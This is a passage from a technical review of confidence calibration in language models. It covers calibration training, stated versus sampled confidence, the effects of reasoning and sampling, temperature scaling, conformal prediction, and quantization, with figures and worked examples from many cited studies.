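Fine-tuning worked better than a fitted temperature on familiar questions for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it was clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, tied for Llama and worse for Vicuna. OLMo 2's fitted temperature had also transferred worst of the four. Training on the questions themselves can correct distortions that differ from question to question, which a single temperature can't do.

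The result depends on which probabilities are checked, and these figures concern only the option the model chose. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration over all four options, the temperature did better on familiar questions for every model (0.036 against 0.080 for OLMo 2).

Fine-tuning did not consistently make the models' general answers worse. Scores moved by at most 1.3 points in either direction on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers with those of a strong reference model. In direct comparisons with the model before fine-tuning, the new version won 62% of the time for OLMo 2 and 52% for Llama, but 46% for Vicuna and 47% for Mistral. All the calibration figures come from multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the method also makes confidence in free-form answers more accurate.

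A stronger variant, which also computed the loss on the question text, raised accuracy on the familiar mixture to 83–85% for three of the models. Their ECE on that mixture was 0.09 to 0.10, even though the loss penalized ECE. On ARC-Challenge, this variant was about as accurate as the simpler one, so most of the extra accuracy did not transfer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to an accuracy threshold above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. But a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy always has an ECE of zero, so the threshold can't be a general limit on calibration and at most describes what this kind of training achieves.

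### Agreement among samples as a training target

A right-or-wrong verdict is a coarse target for a confidence. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a finer one, in three steps:

1. They sample several answers to each question and turn each into a vector that represents its meaning. From the similarities between the vectors they build a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1, and compute the entropy $-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$. If all answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If $N$ answers have nothing in common, the entropy is $\ln N$.
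2. An entropy is not a probability, so they fit a logistic curve with two parameters (Platt scaling) that maps it to the chance that the answer is wrong. This step needs labelled answers.
3. They train the model by GRPO to state that chance itself. The reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated number and the target, with all differences below 0.05 counting as 0.05.

Training changes only an adapter for the confidence and leaves the answers fixed, so it can't reduce accuracy. The model then states in one response a confidence that would otherwise take repeated sampling to estimate.

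With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, ECE was 0.072, against 0.157 for a version trained with squared error as the reward. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, it was 0.03 against 0.33. But AUROC on GSM8K was nearly the same (0.667 and 0.669), so the two versions ranked answers about equally well and differed mainly in their overall level of confidence. Recalibration with some labelled GSM8K answers could probably have removed most of that difference. On the factual questions, the squared-error version ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815. The experiment covers only one model.

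The target fails when all the samples agree on a wrong answer, because the entropy is then zero and training rewards high confidence in the error.

### What the models learn to predict

Training on correct verdicts ought to avoid that weakness, but there is evidence that it often does not. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were absent from the training set. For each question, the target was the probability $p_{\text{right}}$ that the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with that target and with the consistency of the model's answers,

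$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, right or wrong. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88, while its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the prediction came from a linear probe on the network's internal state instead of from words, so the comparison reflects both the training and the change in how confidence was measured. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained prediction correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never fell below chance (25%), even though the model reliably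 chose the same wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. This seems to be because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every subject. Across 38,581 test questions, as distance from the nearest training questions increased, predictions tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). During training, models learned to track consistency first and accuracy later.

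Yax and colleagues interpret this as reflecting two kinds of knowledge. A model can use its internal state to tell how concentrated its answer is on any question. But it has to learn how well it does on a topic from examples of its performance, much as an outside observer would, and that knowledge does not extend to other topics.

The study is limited evidence about RLCR because the adapter that produced the prediction could no longer answer questions and the models did no step-by-step reasoning. The correlation with consistency also doesn't rule out that the prediction contains some information about accuracy beyond what consistency provides. We can therefore only infer that stated confidence after RLCR behaves the same way. This would fit an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere, but so would other explanations.

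### Confident errors and later training

If a model's confidence follows its consistency, it can be perfectly calibrated while its confident errors go unnoticed. Suppose a model is almost fully consistent on 1,000 questions and right on 800 of them. The calibrated confidence is 0.8 for every answer, which doesn't distinguish the 200 errors from the correct answers. The calibration error is zero and the refinement error is 0.16. Finding those errors takes information from outside the model, such as a document, a second model, or labelled questions from the same field. This gives developers a reason to include questions from the intended field in confidence training rather than rely on transfer from mathematics or trivia.

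Later training can also make both kinds of knowledge less reliable. What a model has learned about its performance on a topic becomes outdated when that performance changes. Consistency changes with the model, but preference tuning or RLVR can raise it without making more answers right. If such a stage raises the probability of an answer from 0.7 to 0.95, confidence based on consistency will also rise, but accuracy will not. Early confidence training therefore does not protect calibration against later training that rewards only correctness or style.

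Training confidence only after the answers also has a drawback. Damani and colleagues started from a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and stated confidence on the squared error. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69 when RLCR trained answers and confidence together. The Brier score of 0.24 is again about what a constant report of 62% would get. They suspect that RLVR had left too little variety in the model's outputs for further reinforcement learning to work on. The RLVR model's token probabilities still ranked its answers fairly well, so the model had kept some information about which were likely to be correct. Training on a target computed from the model's own probabilities or samples might bring that information into the stated confidence, but Jenane and colleagues started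 from an ordinary chat model and did not try their method after RLVR.

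## Answering: the choice of signal, reasoning and sampling

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its measured confidence in an answer depends on which signal the developer reads, whether the model reasons before answering, how the developer samples its output, and how the user words the question.

### Asking the model or counting its answers

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on three sets of factual questions. It concluded that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. However, many of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so the baseline was semantic confidence, measured by grouping ten sampled answers by meaning and taking the largest group's share.

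Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often lowered ECE further. With GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, ECE was 0.256 for sampling, 0.234 for a single stated guess and 0.065 for the best of four guesses. But after temperature scaling, the three Brier scores were similar (0.223, 0.214 and 0.209). Listing alternatives seems to have helped more by lowering confidence overall than by separating right answers from wrong ones.

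The paper also reports that chain-of-thought did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.068 without. But the version with reasoning asked for the confidence in a second turn, and asking in a second turn without reasoning gave an ECE of 0.131. Compared with this two-turn version, which is the fairer baseline, reasoning helped slightly on all three datasets.

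### Eighty models on one test

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three signals in 80 models of 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. One prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging words wherever it was unsure. A separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read the response with the number removed and scored how certain it sounded.

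On average, the words did best, with ECE and AUROC both roughly 10% better than those of the next best signal. Individual models differ a good deal:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: tokens | ECE: number | ECE: words | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: number | AUROC: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
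| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 0.363 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 84.0% | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.785 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 84.1% | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

The token signal is at a disadvantage here because it averages over the whole response, including the explanation. Suppose a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, plus the answer letter. The geometric mean is 0.950 if the letter's probability is 1 and 0.944 if it is 0.5. The study therefore provides little evidence about the probability of the answer letter alone, which the earlier multiple-choice experiments measured.

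Confidence expressed in words has problems too. The smallest models often ignored the instructions, and the judge gave those responses low scores. Most of the responses were wrong, so the low scores raised AUROC even though the model hadn't expressed any doubt. The judge's scale also matters. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models order probability words much as people do but are not calibrated in reading them, so a judge could rank answers well and still assign the wrong numbers. Tian and colleagues tested two ways of assigning numbers to GPT-4's probability words. ECE on SciQ was 0.148 when the numbers came from a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they came from the accuracy measured for each word on other questions.

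In Tao and colleagues' full results, the ECE of the stated number fell with post-training in all six pairs of base and tuned Qwen3 models, while the ECE of token probabilities rose in all six. They conclude that post-training improves all three signals, but these results contradict that for token probabilities.

They also drew ten further samples from seven tuned Qwen3 models and measured how many agreed with the original answer. In every model, this agreement gave a lower ECE than any of the three signals. The 32B model had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817. Tian and colleagues had found the reverse, but on short factual questions. The results may differ because each MMLU-Pro sample contained its own explanation, which gave the samples more room to diverge where the model was unsure, though the models were also newer.

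### Larger models and thinking mode

Larger model size and thinking mode both lowered ECE, mainly by raising accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For stated confidence, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 without thinking for all eight tuned Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The smallest model answered a quarter of the questions correctly and the largest almost three quarters, but both apparently stated about 90% confidence on average. With thinking, the sums are between 0.90 and 0.97, so thinking did not make the models more cautious.

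Thinking made the models' stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all but the 0.6B model of the eight tested. But the accuracy figures for thinking mode may be too high. Tao and colleagues discarded responses without a readable answer and confidence, 17% on average, and reasoning models often ran out of tokens before finishing. If that happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier.

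### Whether longer reasoning helps stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models of about 32 billion parameters. They reduced the influence of accuracy on the comparison by including factual questions, on which reasoning helps little. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

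On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct answered 71.8% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.129, while a reasoning model from the same family answered 72.7% correctly with an ECE of 0.042. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers confidence levels in the bins around 85% and 95%. In another pair, the reasoning model was 7 points less accurate on a second set of factual questions but still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246).

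Most of these pairs also differ in training, so the comparison alone cannot show that reasoning improves calibration. To test this, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but not in the chat models. It got worse when they removed the passages where a model explored alternatives or backtracked. Chat models became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of such reasoning, but telling a model to reason about its confidence helped much less.

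These results are compatible with the damage Damani and colleagues found after RLVR. They compared a base model with its RLVR version, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that were already overconfident.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) present evidence on the other side in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the experts' confidence label (low, medium, high or very high), and asked models to restore it. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence more as its thinking budget grew. Even at its best budget, it chose the right label 45.0% of the time, no better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without reasoning, and its labels were about a quarter of a level too high on average.

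This experiment measures how well a model estimates other people's certainty about a claim, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured how well it estimates its own chance of being right. A model could improve at one while getting worse at the other. The climate result is a warning for users who ask how firmly science supports a claim, but it does not show that longer reasoning makes a model overrate its own answers.

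### Why reasoning breaks semantic calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that a base model's semantic confidence will be calibrated when the model can tell, before it starts answering, how often it will reach each answer. Reasoning breaks this condition, since a model usually cannot tell this in advance for a many-step problem.

Reasoning does not reliably supply the missing information either. A single chain leads to one answer and does not show which answers other chains would reach.

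The theory does not predict the direction of the error. In the experiments, base models that reasoned were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times. Thirty chains reach the right answer, and the other 20 contain various errors and end in a dozen different numbers, so the semantic confidence is 0.6. If the most common answer is right on 97 of 100 such problems, the model is underconfident by 0.37. The 0.6 is too low for the most common answer, but it is a good estimate of the chance that a single chain is right.

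A shared mistake has the opposite effect. If 35 of the 50 chains leave out the same condition, their wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. More shared mistakes on hard problems could explain this, but the experiments did not test it.

### Temperature, voting and best-of-n

Sampling temperature divides the logits before the model draws each token. Unlike temperature scaling, it changes the generated text. If an answer is a single token with a probability of 0.7 and there is one alternative, a temperature of 0.5 raises the answer's share of the samples to 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.60. At a temperature near zero, every sample is the same and semantic confidence is 1. The most common answer stays the same while confidence in it changes, so a model calibrated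 at a temperature of 1 becomes overconfident at lower temperatures and underconfident at higher ones.

In longer answers, the temperature affects every token, and a high temperature can also introduce mistakes. *Mapping from Meaning* found that, with GPT-3.5, temperature changes that improved AUROC also lowered accuracy.

Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$, also makes samples agree more. With $p = 0.7$, the answer in the example would appear every time. Tian and colleagues sampled the Claude models with this setting, their default, which may explain part of the overconfidence in those samples.

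Majority voting returns the most common of several answers. It changes which answer the confidence describes without changing the model's distribution. In the seven Qwen3 models, a vote among ten samples raised accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points. But a small number of samples exaggerates the winner's share. If two answers each have a 50% chance, the winner gets 62% of ten samples on average and 56% of fifty.

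Best-of-n selection draws $n$ answers and returns the one that a reward model or other scorer rates highest. Nakkiran and colleagues list it as a possible influence on calibration but did not test it, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a model gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the scorer always prefers A. With $n = 4$, the procedure returns A unless all four samples are B, so it returns A with probability $1 - 0.3^4 = 0.99$. If A is right on 70% of such questions, semantic confidence measured by repeating the whole procedure will be too high by 0.29.

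A scorer that always recognizes the right answer would instead raise accuracy to 92%. The original share of 0.7 would then be too low for questions where the procedure returns A. Confidence in a selected answer therefore has to account for the scorer's reliability, which counting the samples does not measure.

### The same question in other words

All these procedures sample from one wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* also varied the wording, using the 7B base and chat versions of Llama 2. It drew 12 samples per question, either all from one wording or divided among up to six paraphrases. It measured uncertainty by how widely the answers spread in meaning, then tested how well this spread separated right answers from wrong ones.

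| Questions | Model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

The results show that one wording was enough to rank the base model's answers. The paper calls this calibration, but the results don't show that the model's confidence values were right.

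The base model was also sensitive to wording. With two paraphrases of each TriviaQA question and six samples per paraphrase, differences between the paraphrases accounted for 34% of the spread in the base model and 38% in the chat model. The paper puts the figure at about 17% for a model that ignores wording.

With a fixed budget, paraphrasing the question can help more than drawing more samples from one wording. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six samples from six paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.849, while twelve samples from one wording gave 0.835. Pooling samples across wordings also lowers semantic confidence when different wordings lead to different answers. If 90% of the samples favour A under one wording and 90% favour B under another, confidence is 0.9 for each wording alone but 0.5 for the pooled samples.

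## Recalibration after training: temperature scaling and conformal prediction

After choosing a model and a confidence signal, a developer can use labelled answers to correct much of the remaining miscalibration without training the model further. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence, while conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses.

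### Fitting a temperature

For a model that chooses among $K$ options with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the model.
2. Collect $n$ questions with known answers that played no part in training, and record the model's logits.
3. Find the temperature $T > 0$ that minimizes the log loss on these questions, where $y_i$ is the right option for question $i$:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

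4. Divide the logits by this $T$ on every later question before turning them into probabilities.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.98 half the time and 0.80 the other half. It is right on 90% of the answers at 0.98 and 65% of those at 0.80. The best temperature is 1.86, which changes the two confidence levels to 0.89 and 0.68 and lowers ECE from 0.115 to about 0.02. Some error remains because no single temperature can change the two levels to exactly 0.90 and 0.65.

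Fitting the temperature takes little computation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum if the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 questions, so a very small held-out set can make overconfidence much worse. One safeguard is to rule out temperatures below 1.

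Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear recalibration with this property. Giving each answer its own factor or offset can change the top answer.

Temperature scaling can still change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 on one question, and 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 on another. It is slightly more confident on the second question. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.47, so it is now more confident on the first. With more than two options, temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC as well as calibration.

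### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ to the log odds of the confidence. In the yes-or-no example, $a = 0.63$ and $b = -0.25$ give the required 0.90 and 0.65. The offset can also remove a constant reward gap from preference tuning, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and fits a non-decreasing step function. It can correct more irregular miscalibration than Platt scaling, but it needs more data and maps all confidences on the same step to a single value. When developers fit a separate function for each class, the top answer can also change.

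Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared such methods on image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.165 to 0.050, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of coefficients to the logits, overfitted and raised ECE to 0.255. Results on text were closer, and isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on one set of movie reviews (0.017 against 0.026).

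Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class and found that the factors were nearly equal, so a single factor described the distortion well. It is less safe to assume that one factor is enough for preference-tuned language models, because their reward gaps can differ from question to question.

### Why free text is different

A model that writes free text has no short list of answers to rescale. Applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole answers would preserve their ranking, but normalizing the results requires a sum over every possible text. In practice, developers divide each token's logits by the temperature, which can change which answer is most probable.

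Suppose a model opens its reply with one of two tokens, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. After the first token it gives answer A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and after the second it always gives C. A is the most probable answer, at 0.495, and C has a probability of 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the opening probabilities become 0.525 and 0.475, and the probability of A after the first token falls to 0.75. C is then the most probable answer, at 0.475, while A falls to 0.39. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model for which raising the temperature can make the output less varied.

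For most of the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a sampling temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above it. Preference-tuned models often need a temperature higher than 1.5 for calibration, so it is safer to leave the sampling temperature unchanged and apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the resulting confidence scores, such as the share of samples that agree.

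### A bilevel method for preference-tuned models

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one kind of question rarely suits another. Their method, CALM, therefore changes the model as well. It uses bilevel optimization, which nests one optimization inside another. The inner one trains an adapter on example answers with log loss, after scaling and shifting each token's logit by a factor and offset specific to that token. The outer one adjusts these factors and offsets to make predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, which needs no labels. A constraint keeps the inner loss near its minimum so that the model doesn't simply become unsure of everything.

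Jin and colleagues used the same four models that Xiao and colleagues had tested temperature scaling on. The multiple-choice test questions came from a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They fitted both methods once on questions from this mixture and once on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature, same mixture | CALM, same mixture | Temperature, from Alpaca | CALM, from Alpaca |
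|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

On the same mixture, plain temperature scaling was better than CALM for all four models, and it took under a minute compared with about two hours for CALM. When both methods were fitted on Alpaca, CALM was better for every model except OLMo 2. Plain scaling transferred badly because fitting on Alpaca gave the wrong temperature. Llama needed a temperature of 2.18 on the multiple-choice questions, but the Alpaca fit gave 0.53, which made an overconfident model even more confident.

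This is a harsh test, because Alpaca differs from the test questions in both format and subject. Temperatures transferred better when Xiao and colleagues moved them between sets of multiple-choice questions, so a temperature fitted on similar questions can still be worth keeping.

CALM's gains are also less certain than the table suggests. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. With a single factor and offset shared by all tokens, accuracy was 59.9% but ECE was 0.314, so using separate ones for each token seems to have both improved calibration and lowered accuracy. Over three training runs, ECE averaged 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121) and 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085). Jin and colleagues chose CALM's learning rates by lowest ECE, and the values they list for that choice match the reported results, so they may have tuned CALM on the test questions.

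They also trained on factual questions from PopQA and measured semantic confidence on factual questions from TriviaQA. CALM lowered the average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, with almost no change for Llama and OLMo 2. They did not include temperature scaling in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether CALM improves on that simpler method.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A recalibrated confidence comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one, but for a set of answers. Its commonest form, split conformal prediction, starts from $n$ held-out questions and gives the right answer to each a score that is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. A simple choice is

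$$s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

For an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose the model assigned these probabilities to the correct answers on nine held-out questions: 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.08. For 80% coverage, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the threshold is the eighth smallest score, because $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. That score is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. If the options on a new question have probabilities of 0.48, 0.37, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If one option has 0.90, the set contains only that one. This score allows empty sets, which occur when no option reaches 0.35.

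If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right answer when that score is among the eight lowest, so the guaranteed probability is 8/10, regardless of how good the model is.

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning every order of the ten questions is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but a held-out set from last year followed by questions from this year may not.

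The coverage is also only an average. If three quarters of the questions are easy, a method that covers 98% of the easy ones and 66% of the hard ones still reaches 90% overall. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual input from a finite sample, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo's review of 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class or group, but each threshold is then based on fewer held-out cases.

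For free text, the candidate answers usually have to be sampled, and the score can be based on how many samples agree. If every sample is wrong, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct answer. Ashby and colleagues found that methods without access to logits tended to come closer to their target coverage, with smaller sets, than methods that used logits. The studies differ in their models and tasks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

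### What a poor model costs

With exchangeable data, a bad model still reaches its target coverage, but its prediction sets are larger. Suppose the nine-question model had made more confident errors, so that the eighth-highest probability it assigned to a right answer was 0.04 instead of 0.35. The threshold would admit every option above 0.04, and most sets would contain nearly all plausible answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all options has to return all of them.

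The damage in these examples comes mainly from poor separation of right and wrong answers. Correcting the confidence values alone may not shrink the sets, and with some scores it makes them larger. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tested this with adaptive prediction sets (APS), which add answers in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered an image classifier's ECE from 0.088 to 0.036. Coverage stayed at 90%, but the average set grew from 4.91 labels to 6.69. For the simpler score in the worked example, they found no clear relation between calibration and set size.

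Smaller sets are not always better. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) also found that temperature scaling enlarged adaptive sets, but it improved coverage within individual classes. An earlier paper, *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), reported smaller sets after temperature scaling and attributed this to a better ordering of confidences across inputs. These results are mostly from classifiers with many labels, and sets have much less room to grow on a four-option question. A developer who wants both calibrated confidence and small sets can fit a separate temperature for each.

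### When the data change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both rely on the held-out data resembling the data in use. If the source of questions changes, a fitted temperature can be too high or too low, as happened with Llama, and the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction may no longer hold. For example, if the right answer reaches the threshold of 0.35 on only 60% of questions in a new field, coverage is 60%, regardless of the developer's target. The prediction sets may not get larger when this happens, so their size may not reveal the problem.

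The size of the coverage loss under distribution shift is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the strength of the signal barely correlated with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). The study did not test language models, but its result is a reason to check coverage on new labelled cases rather than rely on a shift detector.

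Conformal prediction sets for language models can lose coverage even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when other AI agents in the conversation unanimously supported a wrong answer. On questions where the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%, a larger drop that an operator watching only the average would miss. Changing the model's settings after fitting can also reduce coverage. In one test in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026), mismatched settings lowered average coverage from 90.2% to 63.9%.

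Weighted conformal prediction addresses such shifts by giving more weight to held-out cases that are more common in use than in the held-out set. If 80% of the held-out questions are trivia and 20% are medical, but users ask equal numbers of each, each trivia score gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each medical score a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The method then uses the weighted scores to set the threshold. This restores coverage if the weights are right and the model behaves as before within each subject. It would not fix the failure caused by the other agents, because the mix of questions had not changed. Counting the agents' messages as part of the input would not help either, because the held-out set contains no such inputs to weight. Ashby and colleagues also describe methods that use fixed weights to handle more general departures from exchangeability and bound how much coverage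 can be lost.

Online methods instead correct the error rate as verdicts arrive. Adaptive conformal inference uses the update

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With a target error rate of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses. This needs no model of the shift, but it controls only the long-run average, and it needs the right answer soon after each question. A weather forecaster gets one every day, whereas the operator of a chatbot usually has to pay someone to check.

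## Compression and model updates: when the model changes after its confidence was fitted

Recalibration fits a map to one version of a model, and the map can be wrong for the next version. Suppose preference tuning has squared a model's odds, and an operator corrects this with a temperature of 2. An update then removes the distortion, but the operator keeps the temperature. It now lowers a correct confidence of 0.70 to about 0.60, and a correct 0.90 to 0.75. If the questions are split evenly between these two confidence levels, the ECE is 0.12 with the old temperature and zero without it. An accuracy test on the new version would not reveal the problem, because the temperature does not change the answers.

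Compression changes a model too. Quantization stores its parameters at lower precision, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16, and pruning deletes parts of the network, such as whole layers. Many of these methods run sample text through the model to decide what to round or delete. Researchers call this text "calibration data", although it is unrelated to confidence calibration.

### Quantization and close decisions

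Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, applied GPTQ, a common 4-bit quantization method, to BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Calibration error tended to rise. For LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short text, it rose by 4 percentage points from an already high 38%. But for the smallest OPT model on yes-or-no questions, it fell by 3.5 points from 30%.

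Quantization hardly changed average confidence on HellaSwag in the four models of about 7 billion parameters. The average probability of the right option fell by 3.1 points for LLaMA and by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the others. These models put about 97% on their chosen option, right or wrong, so the average probability of the right option nearly equals accuracy (56.8% and 56.9% for LLaMA before quantization). Proskurina and colleagues describe the fall as a loss of confidence in the right answers, but it mostly means that the compressed models got fewer questions right and stayed just as confident. Refitting a temperature could lower their confidence to match their accuracy, but it could not restore the lost accuracy.

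*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also found that 4-bit quantization changed average confidence little, with exceptions including a 10% drop for Mistral-7B on one dataset.

The questions on which the original model had low confidence changed most. Arithmetic explains part of this. If rounding shifts the log odds by 0.4 against the chosen answer, a confidence of 0.97 falls only to 0.96, but one of 0.55 falls to 0.45 and the model switches to the other answer. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the top answer stays the same as long as every option's score changes by less than half of the top answer's lead over the runner-up.

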